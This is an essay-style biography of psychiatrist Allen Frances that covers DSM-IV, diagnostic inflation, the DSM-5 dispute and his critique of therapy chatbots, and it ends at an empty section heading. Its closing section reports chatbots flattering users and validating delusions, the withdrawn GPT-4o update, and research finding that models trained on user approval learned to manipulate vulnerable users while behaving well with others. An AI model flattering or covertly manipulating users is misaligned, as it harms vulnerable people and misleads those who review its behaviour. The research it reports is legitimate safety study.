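# Allen Frances: DSM-IV chair, critic of diagnostic inflation and of AI chatbots in mental health

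## Career and the writing of DSM-IV

Allen Frances (born 1942) is an American psychiatrist and a professor emeritus at Duke University. He chaired the task force that wrote DSM-IV (1994), the fourth edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, in which the American Psychiatric Association (APA) lists the disorders it recognises and the criteria for diagnosing them. Frances later decided that the manual had defined mental disorders too broadly, as he wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* article *It's not too late to save 'normal'* (2010), and he became the best-known critic of its successor, DSM-5. Since 2025 he has also written steadily about chatbots built on large language models and the people who use them as therapists. His Guilford Press author page, *Allen Frances*, lists a book for clinicians on the subject for December 16, 2026.

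Frances's views on diagnosis draw attention because he once chaired a DSM task force, the job he accuses others of doing badly. The publisher's notice for *Saving Normal* (2013), his book against overdiagnosis, repeats a New York Times description of him as "the most powerful psychiatrist in America". The notice is promotional, but the chair of such a task force does have unusual influence over who counts as ill. His authority on chatbots is more ordinary and comes from decades of practicing and teaching psychotherapy, which people now ask chatbots to provide.

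### The manual and its thresholds

Psychiatrists, insurance companies, drug researchers, courts and schools all use the DSM, according to KUNC's *What's A Mental Disorder?* (2010). In *The Debate Over DSM-5*, a 2014 interview in *Psychotherapy Networker*, Frances said it is also used in decisions about disability, who may adopt a child and who may fly a plane. American insurers want a diagnosis before they pay for a visit, so even clinicians who find the labels unhelpful have to pick one.

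For most disorders the manual lists symptoms and sets a diagnostic threshold, which specifies how many of them a person must have, for how long, and how badly they must interfere with life. The threshold for a major depressive episode is five of nine symptoms for two weeks. *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* (Phillips, Frances and colleagues, 2012), a printed debate among some two dozen psychiatrists, philosophers and others, uses this example to show what a threshold does. If the manual's writers require more symptoms, fewer people qualify and some who are ill go undiagnosed (false negatives). If they require fewer, more people qualify, including some whose sadness is ordinary (false positives). Phillips asks whether any science shows that a person with two weeks of symptoms is ill and a person with one week is not. Without such evidence, the writers have to decide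 which error worries them more.

Committees cannot rely on laboratory tests to set the threshold for a diagnosis. In *A Warning Sign on the Road to DSM-V*, published by *Psychiatric Times* in 2009, Frances pointed out that no biological test was ready for use in the criteria. He also noted that far more people are near the boundary of a disorder than well inside it. A small change in a threshold, such as requiring four symptoms instead of five, can therefore change whether a great many people qualify for a diagnosis.

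### From psychoanalysis to DSM-III

Frances graduated from Columbia College in 1963 and from medical school at SUNY Downstate in 1967, and finished his residency at the New York State Psychiatric Institute in 1971. He then trained as a psychoanalyst at Columbia, receiving his certificate in 1978, and taught the Freud course there for about a decade. Psychoanalysts look for the unconscious motives behind a patient's distress, and many, including Frances, had little interest in diagnostic labels. Robert Spitzer, one of his teachers in the late 1960s, was developing standard diagnostic criteria and interviews and tried to recruit him. Frances liked Spitzer but declined because he thought the interview questions were superficial.

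He went instead to Cornell's medical college in New York, where he ran the outpatient department, started a brief-therapy programme and set up specialist clinics for schizophrenia, depression and anxiety. Outpatient clinicians have to decide whether a person needs treatment at all, which hospital clinicians mostly don't. In *No treatment as the prescription of choice* (1981), Frances complained that therapists recommended treatment almost automatically, without considering whether the patient needed it or whether it could do harm. He described three groups of patients who would do better without treatment: those who get worse in it, those on whom it has no effect, and those who would recover anyway.

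Clinicians will have trouble spotting that last group, because a patient who improves during therapy looks like a success for therapy. Frances made the same point about pills in the 2014 interview. By his estimate, at least half of people with mild problems respond to a placebo, and some then stay on a drug for years because they believe it cured them. In the 1981 paper, he conceded that hardly any research existed to guide the decision, and he offered only preliminary criteria with clinical examples. The paper remains of interest because Frances considered the downsides of an intervention for people who never needed it, as he later did with diagnoses.

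Spitzer tried again in 1977. By then the APA had put him in charge of DSM-III, and psychiatry had been embarrassed when British and American psychiatrists watched the same patients on videotape and reached very different diagnoses. Spitzer wanted explicit criteria, so that two clinicians who asked the same questions would reach the same answer, but there was almost no data to base the criteria on. Frances later said that Spitzer would shut eight or ten specialists in a room, let them shout at one another all morning while he typed, and have a draft ready by the end of lunch. When a dispute dragged on, the loudest or most senior person had the advantage, or whoever had spoken to Spitzer last.

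Frances became involved in DSM-III through a suggestion he now calls screwball. He wanted the manual to include a "masochistic personality disorder" for people who unconsciously sabotage their own happiness. Spitzer rejected the idea because clinicians could never judge such a thing reliably, but then put him to work on the manual. According to Guilford Press, Frances wrote the final version of the section on personality disorders. He also had to explain the new manual to the psychoanalytic associations. Frances told Rubin, in *Allen Frances on the DSM-5, Mental Illness and Humane Treatment*, that he had been one of the conservative voices on DSM-III, mostly without success, although by his own account his first contribution was a proposal to add a diagnosis.

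Frances also sat on the task force for the next revision, DSM-III-R, published in 1987, and he seems to have grown more cautious during that work. The APA had planned a modest correction of DSM-III, but the revision took twice as long as scheduled and, in Frances's account, all the major changes made it easier to qualify for a diagnosis. He objected partly on scientific grounds, because researchers cannot compare findings across editions if the definition of a disorder keeps changing.

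### How DSM-IV vetted its proposals

In 1987 the APA's medical director asked Frances to chair the DSM-IV task force. By one account, the association wanted a known diagnostic conservative because people inside it worried that new disorders were being added on thin evidence and that existing definitions were too loose. Frances remembers the choice as less deliberate. He recalls that nobody interviewed him or asked about his plans, and that he accepted after thinking it over for a day. Duke, by contrast, vetted him for four months before making him chair of psychiatry. He held that post from 1992, two years before DSM-IV was published, until 1998, according to Duke University's *Allen James Frances* and his author profile at The Conversation, though some biographies date the appointment to 1991.

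Frances initially wanted to raise the thresholds for disorders that seemed too easy to diagnose, merge or drop those that made little sense, and describe personality with numbers instead of types. By his account, he gave up all three after about an hour, on a walk along a beach, because he concluded that nobody had any reason to trust his pet ideas over anyone else's. He decided to leave the manual as it was unless strong evidence showed that a change would do more good than harm, and each proposal had to pass three stages of checking.

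The first stage was a systematic review of the published literature, with special attention to the risks of the change. A review can establish whether researchers in different places have described the same kind of patient, and whether the proposed diagnosis predicts anything useful, such as the course of the illness, but it can't answer questions nobody has studied. This is a serious problem for new diagnoses, since researchers tend to study conditions that already have an official name. *DSM-IV and new diagnostic categories* (1992), a paper on the project's decision-making, discusses whether a category should go into the manual to stimulate research or only once the research is done. The DSM-IV rules strongly favored waiting.

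For the second stage, the MacArthur Foundation paid for reanalyses of data that researchers had collected but never fully examined, which the task force could use to answer its own questions. One reanalysis examined adjustment disorder, the diagnosis for someone who reacts to a stressful event with unusual distress. It used two sets of records, covering 6,654 and 2,916 patients, and found that clinicians almost never used the subtypes for social withdrawal and for trouble at work or school. The work group recommended dropping both subtypes. Another reanalysis tested a shorter checklist for generalised anxiety disorder, with six symptoms instead of eighteen, and found that it improved reliability.

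Old data can answer a question only if someone recorded the relevant information. Diagnoses taken from patients' charts have another weakness: clinicians sometimes choose the label that gets the bill paid or carries less stigma, so counts of these diagnoses partly reflect billing habits.

The third stage consisted of field trials, tests of draft criteria on real patients, which the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) funded for twelve disorders. Researchers compared rival versions of the criteria, checking whether the ratings were reliable, whether the results matched clinicians' own diagnoses, and whether the new wording identified the same people as the old. The last check mattered for disorders such as antisocial personality disorder, whose criteria the task force wanted to simplify without changing who received the diagnosis. Nobody measured whether the simpler criteria helped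 clinicians at work, though the task force assumed they would.

A field trial also cannot reproduce what happens after publication, when family doctors apply the criteria in visits of a few minutes and drug companies build advertisements around them. Frances acknowledged this in *Psychiatric Times*, writing that trials of two disorders had predicted no substantial change in their rates, but the rates rose anyway. He has also told Rubin that the task force expected the addition of Asperger's disorder to triple the number of autism diagnoses. These accounts seem to conflict, but they may concern different things, since the autism trial tested the criteria for autistic disorder, while the tripling would have come from a new, related diagnosis.

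Frances gave the three stages a good deal of publicity. The task force enlisted more than 1,000 advisers and sought out those most opposed to each change. In 1991 it published an *Options Book* with the alternative criteria under consideration, so that outsiders could attack them before the decisions were final. Four sourcebooks later set out the evidence and reasoning behind the decisions. Frances told *Psychotherapy Networker* that the whole effort cost $5 million. The task force took no votes. If experts still disagreed after reading the evidence, it treated the disagreement as a sign that the evidence was weak and left the text unchanged.

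### Ninety-four proposals and what the rules let through

Frances says that two of the 94 new diagnoses proposed for DSM-IV were accepted, figures he gave in the 2014 interview and again with Rubin. The two were bipolar II disorder, in which depression alternates with a milder form of mania, and Asperger's disorder, which resembles autism but without the delay in language. The rejected diagnoses included a childhood version of bipolar disorder and masochistic personality disorder, which someone else had proposed again.

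Frances gave both interviews at least twenty years after the work, and the figures support his own claim to restraint, so they are best read as his personal tally. They leave out some of what was new in DSM-IV. It was also the first edition to list acute stress disorder, a short-lived reaction to trauma, and it added subtypes such as rapid cycling for bipolar disorder. More importantly, the task force rewrote the criteria for attention deficit disorder. In his replies in Phillips and colleagues, Frances lists that rewrite with bipolar II and Asperger's as the three decisions that departed from strict conservatism. Loosening the threshold for an existing diagnosis can produce as many new patients as adding a diagnosis, but "two out of 94" doesn't include such changes.

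Frances also required the same strength of evidence to tighten or remove a diagnosis as to add one, so disorders that had entered earlier editions on the opinion of a few specialists could stay without meeting the new standard. Andrew Hinderliter, a linguist who contributed to Phillips and colleagues, applied this criticism to the paraphilias, the manual's category for unusual sexual interests. He argued that psychiatry had classed behaviour such as cross-dressing as a disorder on moral grounds, and that the conservative rule then kept the mistake in place. Frances largely conceded the point about the paraphilias. He wrote that he was much less confident in defending the rule where it had kept harmful diagnoses in the manual, and that it had stopped the task force from taking a stronger stand against overdiagnosis in general. He defended it by saying he knew of no way to shorten the list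 that would not have been arbitrary.

That defence is a little too strong, because the task force did sometimes remove diagnoses. When its child disorders group surveyed 460 child psychiatrists in 1989, 80 percent said they used a diagnosis called identity disorder for adolescents. The task force still took it out of the mental disorders section because no research supported it, and could presumably have removed others for the same reason. The task force chose how high to set the bar for deletion, and Frances has since said that setting it as high as the bar for addition was probably a mistake.

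The APA published DSM-IV in 1994. In the introduction, Frances and his colleagues tried to make clear that the categories were temporarily useful constructs, not a catalogue of real diseases. He later wrote that he was not sure anyone reads the introduction.

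## Diagnostic inflation and the dispute over DSM-5

Frances was fairly happy with DSM-IV when it came out. In a 2013 radio discussion, The Diane Rehm Show's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders, 5th Edition (DSM-5)*, he said that diagnoses of attention deficit disorder had since tripled, adult bipolar disorder had doubled and autism had risen almost 40-fold. He does not believe that people became sicker, arguing that human nature is stable while labels can change very quickly. He uses the term "diagnostic inflation" for the spread of psychiatric diagnoses to people whose distress is within the normal range. In *Saving Normal*, he describes such distress as "the typical perturbations that are part of everyone's life".

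### From a looser criterion to a prescription

In *Saving Normal*, Frances describes a process that starts with a diagnostic criterion that is easy to meet. Drug companies then use it to persuade people that everyday troubles are an untreated illness. Since 1997 they have been able to do this by advertising directly to American consumers, a practice Frances says only New Zealand also allows. The viewer goes to a family doctor, who has little psychiatric training and, by Frances's estimate, about seven minutes for the visit. The insurer won't pay without a diagnosis, and a sales representative may have left free samples, so the patient goes home with a diagnosis and a drug. *The Need for Caution in Diagnosing and Treating Mental Disorders* (Frances and Raven, 2013) reports that doctors other than psychiatrists prescribe 79 percent of antidepressants and 51 percent of antipsychotics in the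 United States.

An invented example shows why a small loosening of diagnostic criteria worries Frances. Suppose 50 people in a town of 1,000 have a disorder. Under strict criteria, doctors diagnose 40 of them and mislabel 19 of the 950 people without it, so 68 percent of the 59 diagnoses are correct. Under looser criteria, they diagnose 45 and mislabel 95, so only 32 percent of the 140 diagnoses are correct. Doctors find five more ill people but mislabel 76 more well ones. They still judge 90 percent of the well people correctly, but the well outnumber the ill by nineteen to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces most of the diagnoses.

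Whether the looser criteria do more harm than good depends on what happens next. They are clearly better if the five would otherwise have killed themselves and the 76 only get a leaflet. But Frances expects many of the 76 to get a drug that they may take for years. The example also assumes, unrealistically, that someone knows who is really ill.

Finally, Frances argues that the mildly troubled use up money and clinicians' time that the severely ill need. He has been careless with the figures here. On the radio he said that a third of people with severe depression have no contact with a mental health clinician, but he told Psychotherapy Networker that only a third get to see one. His claim that treating the first group deprives the second is also weaker than the rest of his argument. He counts a million psychiatric patients in prison, but he attributes that number to fifty years of closing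 psychiatric beds without enough treatment or housing to replace them. Prescribing fewer antidepressants to the mildly sad would not by itself provide that housing.

### What happened after DSM-IV

Attention deficit disorder fits this account well. Frances says the task force loosened the criteria slightly, on good evidence, and that the change had little commercial value until companies had expensive new drugs to sell and the right to advertise them. Frances and Raven reported that by 2013 doctors had diagnosed 11 percent of school-aged children, compared with DSM-IV's estimate of 3 to 5 percent. The rise alone doesn't show whether the new patients are ill. Frances has better evidence in a Canadian study, which found that children born in December, the youngest in their school year, were diagnosed more often than those born in January. Birth month should not cause a disorder, so doctors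 were probably mistaking some immaturity for illness, though they may also have been missing some of the older children.

He gives a similar account of bipolar II disorder, which the task force added on substantial evidence and drug companies later exploited. But the DSM-IV task force had rejected a childhood version of bipolar disorder, and Frances and Raven still cite a 40-fold rise in diagnoses among the young between 1994–95 and 2002–03. Marketing and professional fashion can evidently produce many diagnoses without a new entry in the manual.

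Drug marketing can't be the main cause of the overdiagnosis of autism because, as Frances pointed out on the radio, there is no medication for autism. He blames schools instead. Many give children with the diagnosis smaller classes and individual attention, and he thinks any diagnosis that brings a benefit will be overused. He would let educators use educational tests to decide who needs help in school.

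Frances repeated the argument in a June 2025 New York Times essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *Autism rates have increased 60-fold. I played a role in that* (2025). He was answering Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, who blames vaccines and environmental toxins for the rise. Frances wrote that autism diagnoses went from an estimated one child in 2,500 to one in 150 within a decade of the decision to add Asperger's disorder, and have since reached one in 31. These figures amount to an 80-fold rise, rather than the 60-fold rise in the title. He wrote that classic autism was hard to confuse with anything else, but clinicians could easily mistake shyness or eccentricity for Asperger's. He also said that online communities now encourage people to diagnose themselves.

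Frances accepts part of the blame in the essay, but his account of what the task force expected has changed. He wrote in 2025 that the task force had predicted a modest increase, whereas in earlier interviews he recalled expecting rates to triple or more.

### The warning of 2009 and the reply

Robert Spitzer, who had led DSM-III, began the public campaign against DSM-5. The APA had made the people working on the new manual sign confidentiality agreements, and Spitzer argued that secrecy prevented the exchange of information that science depends on, according to h-madness' *A Moment of Crisis in the History of American Psychiatry* (2010). Frances agreed but repeatedly declined to join the campaign. He changed his mind at a party during the APA's annual meeting in May 2009, when friends told him about the disorders they hoped to add and he worked out that he qualified for five of them.

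Psychiatric Times published his warning the next month. Frances conceded that readers might suspect him of protecting his own manual, then argued that the leaders of DSM-5 wanted a "paradigm shift" although nobody had learned enough about the causes of mental disorders to support one. He quoted David Kupfer, who chaired the task force, as saying that there were "no constraints on the degree of change". The work groups had no agreed standard of evidence, and most of their members had spent their careers in university clinics with highly selected patients. He wrote that such experts worry about the cases they miss but rarely about false positives in a family doctor's office. He predicted that the proposed diagnoses for mild or early forms of illness could label tens of millions of people. He asked the APA's trustees to appoint an external review committee.

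Alan Schatzberg, the APA's president, and James Scully, its medical director, replied within days, with Kupfer and his deputy, Darrel Regier. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2009), also in the magazine, they called the process the most open in the manual's history and cited 13 international conferences and more than 150 experts from 16 countries. They wrote that the confidentiality agreements protected intellectual property and had not stopped anyone from discussing the work publicly. They accused Frances of treating work in progress as final decisions.

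They also made the substantive argument that leaving DSM-IV alone would preserve its mistakes, since clinicians complained that its categories fitted their patients poorly and researchers doubted that the categories were valid. This is a good point, given how many old diagnoses DSM-IV had kept without strong evidence. On openness, according to *Debating DSM-5*, the task force did post draft criteria in February 2010, but only after psychiatrists had complained about decisions made behind closed doors.

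Frances kept up the campaign for years in blogs, articles and letters to the trustees. More than 50 mental health associations supported a petition for an independent scientific review, but the APA kept its review internal. By May 2012 he wanted the manual taken away from the APA, arguing in the New York Times that it should lose its "nearly century-old monopoly on defining mental illness" (quoted in First Things, *Diagnosing the D.S.M*, 2012). He later proposed a regulator for diagnoses, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, because he thinks new psychiatric diagnoses are more dangerous than new drugs.

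The APA released results from its field trials in the same month. The researchers had tested whether different clinicians would give the same patient the same diagnosis, and agreement was generally disappointing. An open letter to APA members in Psychiatric Times had predicted "artificially low reliabilities" because of the trials' design, so the low agreement may partly reflect a poor test. The task force was also behind schedule and had dropped a follow-up quality check. Frances and Raven further complained that no family physicians took part, although they would be the manual's main users.

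The APA then dropped two of the most disputed diagnoses, attenuated psychosis syndrome and mixed anxiety and depression, along with a complicated system of symptom ratings. It kept binge-eating disorder, mild neurocognitive disorder and a new diagnosis for children with frequent temper outbursts, and published DSM-5 in May 2013. Kupfer assured Rehm's listeners that the criteria for attention deficit disorder would not expand. Frances was right to disagree, since DSM-5 let symptoms begin as late as age twelve instead of seven and required fewer symptoms in adults.

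Rehm also asked Kupfer about hurried doctors. He replied that any diagnosis, including one of diabetes, takes time and training, and that society has to decide what resources to provide. That's true, but anyone writing a manual who knows that most of its users are in a hurry can set the thresholds with that in mind.

### Grief, psychosis risk and "behavioral addictions"

The best-known change in DSM-5 concerned grief. DSM-IV normally required a depressive episode to last two weeks, but after the death of a loved one it required at least two months, according to *The third wave of biological psychiatry*. Clinicians could make the diagnosis sooner if the mourner was suicidal, psychotic or severely impaired. DSM-5 removed this "bereavement exclusion". A diagnosis of major depression requires five symptoms, and Frances objected that a widow who is sad, has lost interest in things, eats and sleeps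 badly and has little energy could now qualify two weeks after the death.

Frances gives the example of a bereaved mother whose primary care doctor put her on an antidepressant after two weeks. She became suicidal, stopped taking the drug and gradually improved with counselling and a grief group. A single case can't show that the drug made her worse, and a doctor who prescribed so quickly may not have consulted any edition of the manual.

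The old rule was inconsistent because a bereaved person had to wait longer for the diagnosis than someone just as miserable after a divorce, who could receive it at two weeks. The APA fixed this by treating death like other losses, but it could instead have extended the longer wait to divorce or unemployment. Frances seems to have the better argument here, since DSM-IV already made exceptions for the most dangerous cases.

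Attenuated psychosis syndrome, first called "psychosis risk syndrome", was a proposed diagnosis for young people with faint or occasional versions of the hallucinations and delusions found in schizophrenia. Its supporters hoped that early treatment would prevent the full illness, which they believed becomes harder to treat the longer it lasts. William Carpenter, who chaired the DSM-5 work group on psychoses, was a prominent supporter. In *Dr Frances Responds to Dr Carpenter* (2009), Frances wrote that their most important disagreement by far was over the proposal to make such early diagnoses official.

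Frances objected to diagnosing people as being at risk of psychosis. Because schizophrenia is rare, he expected only a small proportion of those diagnosed to ever become psychotic. In 2009 doctors had no proven way to prevent psychosis in that minority, and many of the others would probably receive antipsychotics anyway. He told Rehm that children on these drugs can gain about a pound a week, with a risk of diabetes and perhaps a shorter life. The label would also cause fear, and Frances doubted that being at risk of a disease is itself a disease. Early treatment might still be worth offering if someone found one that was safe and effective.

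Frances also opposed a proposed group of "behavioral addictions" to shopping, sex, food, video games and the internet. He argued in *Psychiatric Times* that these diagnoses would turn bad habits into illnesses, reduce people's responsibility for their actions, and complicate disability claims and court cases. The APA accepted only gambling as a behavioral addiction and listed internet gaming as a condition for further study. Frances now says chatbots foster behavioral addiction, though he has declined to propose a diagnosis for it.

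### Testing the claim

If successive editions have loosened the criteria, more people in the same group should qualify under each new edition. Fabiano and Haslam (2020) tested this in *Diagnostic inflation in the DSM* by collecting 123 studies in which researchers had diagnosed one sample with two consecutive editions at the same time. They divided the rate under the later edition by the rate under the earlier one, so a sample in which 10 percent qualified under DSM-IV and 15 percent under DSM-5 would have a ratio of 1.5. The average of their 476 ratios was 1.0, which means no inflation overall.

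Haslam and Fabiano's *Is psychiatry shrinking what's considered normal*, in The Conversation, gave averages of 1.11 for DSM-III-R, 0.95 for DSM-IV and 1.01 for DSM-5, none of which differed reliably from 1. Because the same people were diagnosed both ways, neither advertising nor a real change in illness can explain the result. This result is a serious problem for Frances's prediction that DSM-5 would bring "diagnostic hyperinflation". Some disorders did inflate in DSM-5, including generalised anxiety disorder and several eating disorders, but the criteria for autism became significantly stricter. Frances nevertheless wrote in 2025 that DSM-5 had pushed autism rates up further.

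*Kaleidoscope*, a column in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, went too far in inferring that changes in the apparent prevalence of illnesses generally do not come from changes in the manuals. Fabiano and Haslam compared each disorder with its own earlier version, so a new diagnosis such as Asperger's or bipolar II could add patients without affecting their average. They acknowledge that the manual has expanded in this way. Studies in which researchers apply the criteria carefully also can't show how a family doctor applies them in a seven-minute visit. The meta-analysis therefore counts against the first step in Frances's account, the general loosening of criteria, but leaves the later steps untested. If the later steps cause most of the harm, rewriting the manual will help less than restricting advertising or paying for longer visits.

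Several researchers have tried to separate a real increase in autism from one caused by changes in diagnosis. Hansen and colleagues studied Danish children born between 1980 and 1991 and attributed about 60 percent of the rise to changes in reporting practices, namely new diagnostic criteria and the inclusion of outpatients in the national register, according to *Diagnostic inflation in autism spectrum disorder*. The new criteria were not those of DSM-IV, because Danish doctors use the World Health Organization's classification. In California, King and Bearman attributed 26.4 percent of the increase between 1992 and 2005 to diagnostic change, according to *Autism prevalence and the limits of diagnostic expansion*. They counted people whose earlier diagnosis was replaced by autism or who had autism added to it, which leaves out children who would previously have had no diagnosis.

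Lundström and colleagues examined the question more directly in Swedish twins. Registered autism diagnoses rose among children born from 1993 to 2002, but the share whose parents described autistic symptoms in telephone interviews stayed the same. *Neonatal Jaundice and Autism* objects that parents' memories are unreliable and that Lundström and colleagues did not report when the interviews took place. Even so, these studies support Frances's view that much of the rise is diagnostic, though not his stronger claim that the changes in DSM-IV can explain it. Looser use of fairly stable criteria may account for a good deal of the rise, as *Autism spectrum disorder* argues, and this would also fit Fabiano and Haslam's result.

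### People who were missed

A rise in diagnoses can still be good if the new patients needed help. A caller to Rehm's programme, whose daughter had Asperger's, asked whether the rise meant that clinicians had become better at spotting it. When her daughter was diagnosed at eight, nobody at the school had heard of the condition. Another parent said her child's assessment had taken two and a half hours and no family she knew of wanted the label for an academic advantage. Frances told both that the diagnosis had helped people like them but that there had been a "big overshoot". In the 2025 essay, he again conceded that wider criteria had brought treatment and school services to people whom clinicians would once have missed.

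Nobody has measured how much autism is overdiagnosed. The child psychiatrist Emily Simonoff disagrees with Frances and has argued that there is no evidence that clinicians are diagnosing autism in people without significant impairment. *Changes in the profile of adults diagnosed as autistic since 2010* (Sadik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of more than 33 million adults in Britain and Sweden. Among British adults with a new autism diagnosis, the share with a history of epilepsy fell from 10 to 4 percent between 2010 and 2023, while the share with a history of anxiety rose from 29 to 58 percent. This change in who is diagnosed may mean that clinicians have learned to recognise less obvious autism, especially in women, or that they are mistaking anxiety for it. Sadik and colleagues leave the question open.

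Critics can fairly say that Frances helped to create what he attacks, and he largely agrees. In *Saving Normal* he writes that DSM-IV contributed directly to the "false epidemics" of autism, attention deficit disorder and adult bipolar disorder, and that his task force should have printed warnings about overdiagnosis. He still blames the manual's misuse mainly on drug companies. That excuse is more convincing for attention deficit disorder than for autism, where the task force added a diagnosis with a blurred boundary and did not foresee how schools would use it.

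### Against a DSM-6

Frances now opposes any DSM-6. He said in Psychiatric Times' *AI in 2025* (2025) that expanding diagnosis had led to overdiagnosis and diverted scarce resources from the severely ill. The following month the APA published five papers on the manual's future. Amador Rivera discusses them in *Notes from a South American Psychiatrist on the Future DSM*. The association is considering renaming the manual the "Diagnostic and Scientific Manual", according to Psychiatric News (2026).

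*The Future DSM* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) describes a planned manual that would record patients' social circumstances and functioning and make room for biological markers. Frances called a similar ambition premature in 2009. He might be happier with the proposal to let clinicians choose a broad diagnosis first and a more specific one later, since he has long wanted diagnoses "written in pencil". A doctor who must give the insurer a code after the first visit could at least give a less definite one.

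## How chatbots harm patients, in Frances's account

Frances began writing about chatbots because the website Psychotherapy.net invited him to write an essay on whether artificial intelligence would replace human therapists. His granddaughter suggested giving a chatbot the same question. In an interview with David Webb, who runs the newsletter All About Psychology, Frances said the chatbot took only seconds to produce a summary "almost as good as mine", and that the experience left him "intrigued and terrified" (*Dr. Allen Frances on Mental Health Chatbots and the Future of Therapy*, 2026).

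In the essay *Will Computers Replace Psychotherapists?* (undated, probably from 2023), Frances predicted that computers would replace most therapists, but he thought the chatbots of the time were "far from ready for prime time" and could do great damage. The 2023 date fits his mention of a chatbot that declared love for a tester and advised him to leave his wife, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot did with a New York Times columnist that February. It also fits ChatGPT's answer below the essay, which gives September 2021 as its last update.

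By 2025 Frances had a much higher opinion of chatbots' skill, but not of their safety. The *British Journal of Psychiatry* published his main statement, *Warning* (2025), in August. In September, *Stay Updated on AI Chatbots With a New Series From Allen Frances* (2025) announced his weekly series for *Psychiatric Times*, "AI Chatbots: The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly". He admits in the journal article that his opinions and predictions rest "mostly on intuition and experience, not facts", since researchers had run only a few randomised trials, but he is less modest in his pieces for *Psychiatric Times*.

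### The benefits he grants

Frances wrote in *Warning* that the recent chatbot therapy sessions he had reviewed had "all been good, some brilliant", and that he would have taken the chatbots for experienced clinicians. He doesn't report how many sessions he read, which chatbots produced them or what was wrong with the patients. A transcript also doesn't show whether the patient recovers, however well the therapist talks.

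His other arguments for chatbots are mostly practical. Chatbots cost little or nothing and are available when a problem arises, so patients don't have to reconstruct it days later. They remember earlier sessions, and many people find it easier to confess something shameful to a machine. Frances also hopes they will combine the best techniques of more than 50 rival schools of therapy, which human therapists have been too tribal to do. They could play patients, so that trainees don't make their first mistakes on real ones. He told Webb that the World Health Organization estimates that a billion people need mental health help and only a million clinicians can provide it, or one for every thousand people.

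He therefore expects chatbots to take over most therapy for everyday problems and milder disorders, and can imagine almost everyone consulting one many times a day. This fits badly with his earlier work. Frances has argued since 1981 that many people with mild problems recover anyway or respond to a placebo. If so, their satisfaction with a chatbot is weak evidence that it helped. He even sees a benefit in universal use blurring the boundary between disorder and normality, because nobody would then feel stigma about being in therapy. He comes closest to his old complaint about diagnostic inflation in a short warning about "career patienthood", in which people identify too closely with their disorders.

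Frances cites one of the few randomised trials, which addresses part of this objection. Heinz and colleagues (2025) studied 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They assigned each person to either Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth, or a waiting list. After four weeks, depression symptoms in the Therabot group had fallen by an average of 51 percent and anxiety symptoms by 31 percent, considerably more than in the waiting-list group. The comparison accounts for people who would have recovered anyway, but it does not rule out a placebo effect, because people on a waiting list know they are not being treated.

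The trial also provides little evidence about the patients Frances worries about most, because the researchers excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. Unlike ChatGPT users, participants had staff who monitored their conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses from Therabot.

Other evidence of benefit is also encouraging but limited. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of studies in adolescents and young adults, found small-to-moderate reductions in depression, anxiety and stress. *AI-enabled and comparator digital interventions for adolescent mental health (2020–2025)*, a scoping review, found short-term improvement in some studies, but whether it lasts is uncertain.

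### From engagement to flattery

Frances set out his account of the harm most clearly in *Medical Morality vs Chatbot Morality* (2025), written for Psychiatric Times with the psychiatrists Reynolds and Alexopoulos. Companies make more money when people spend more time with a chatbot, so they train it to please. This tends to make it sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with its users and compliments them. For someone nervous about a new job, this can work much like supportive therapy. But a man who believes his neighbors are spying on him needs reality testing, which is help checking the belief against the evidence. If the chatbot agrees with him instead, his delusion may grow stronger and he may act on it.

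In *Warning*, Frances says he thinks chatbots are risky for people who have psychosis, bipolar disorder or an eating disorder, who are suicidal or harm themselves, who have violent impulses, or who are drawn to conspiracy theories or to religious or political extremism. By December 2026 he was telling Webb that people with chronic social isolation, addictive tendencies or dementia also shouldn't use a chatbot therapist until the products are much safer. The list is now very long. It includes lonely people, who are presumably among the keenest users, and extremism, which isn't a psychiatric diagnosis. Since Frances criticizes loose diagnostic criteria, one would expect him to specify how much isolation should rule out a chatbot therapist.

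Frances offers little evidence that companies train chatbots to maximise screen time. In a review of chatbot harms that summer, his reference for this was a consultancy's guide to measuring referral marketing. OpenAI denied the claim in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), writing that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. A company's description of its own motives is not strong evidence either. Frances also wrote that chatbots work to increase advertising revenue, but in 2025 OpenAI earned most of its money from subscriptions and had to pay for the computing behind every extra message. It still had a reason to make subscribers want to come back.

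Frances's claim about sycophancy is better supported, and sycophancy can arise even if developers aren't trying to increase screen time. Developers commonly ask people to compare two answers and then train the model towards the kind they prefer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches their own views, and sometimes choose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. All five assistants they tested were sycophantic. Frances cites the paper as showing that chatbots may encourage people to expand on "their weird thoughts", but Sharma and colleagues tested such things as feedback on poems and answers to factual questions, not conversations with disturbed patients.

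Another paper would have supported his argument better, though he cites it only in a passage about marketing. Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to win the approval of simulated users, some of whom were seeking something like therapy. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. If real chatbots do anything similar, a psychiatrist could read many good sessions and miss the problem.

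OpenAI provided an example outside the laboratory in April 2025, when it released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days because the new version flattered people. The company said the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but the update scored well on the standard tests and early users seemed to like it.

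Frances is right that a company trying to please its customers can produce a dangerously agreeable chatbot. But OpenAI said the cause was training on users' approval, not on the time they spent with the chatbot. A company could therefore truthfully deny that it maximises screen time and still have the problem he describes.

### The review with Ramos

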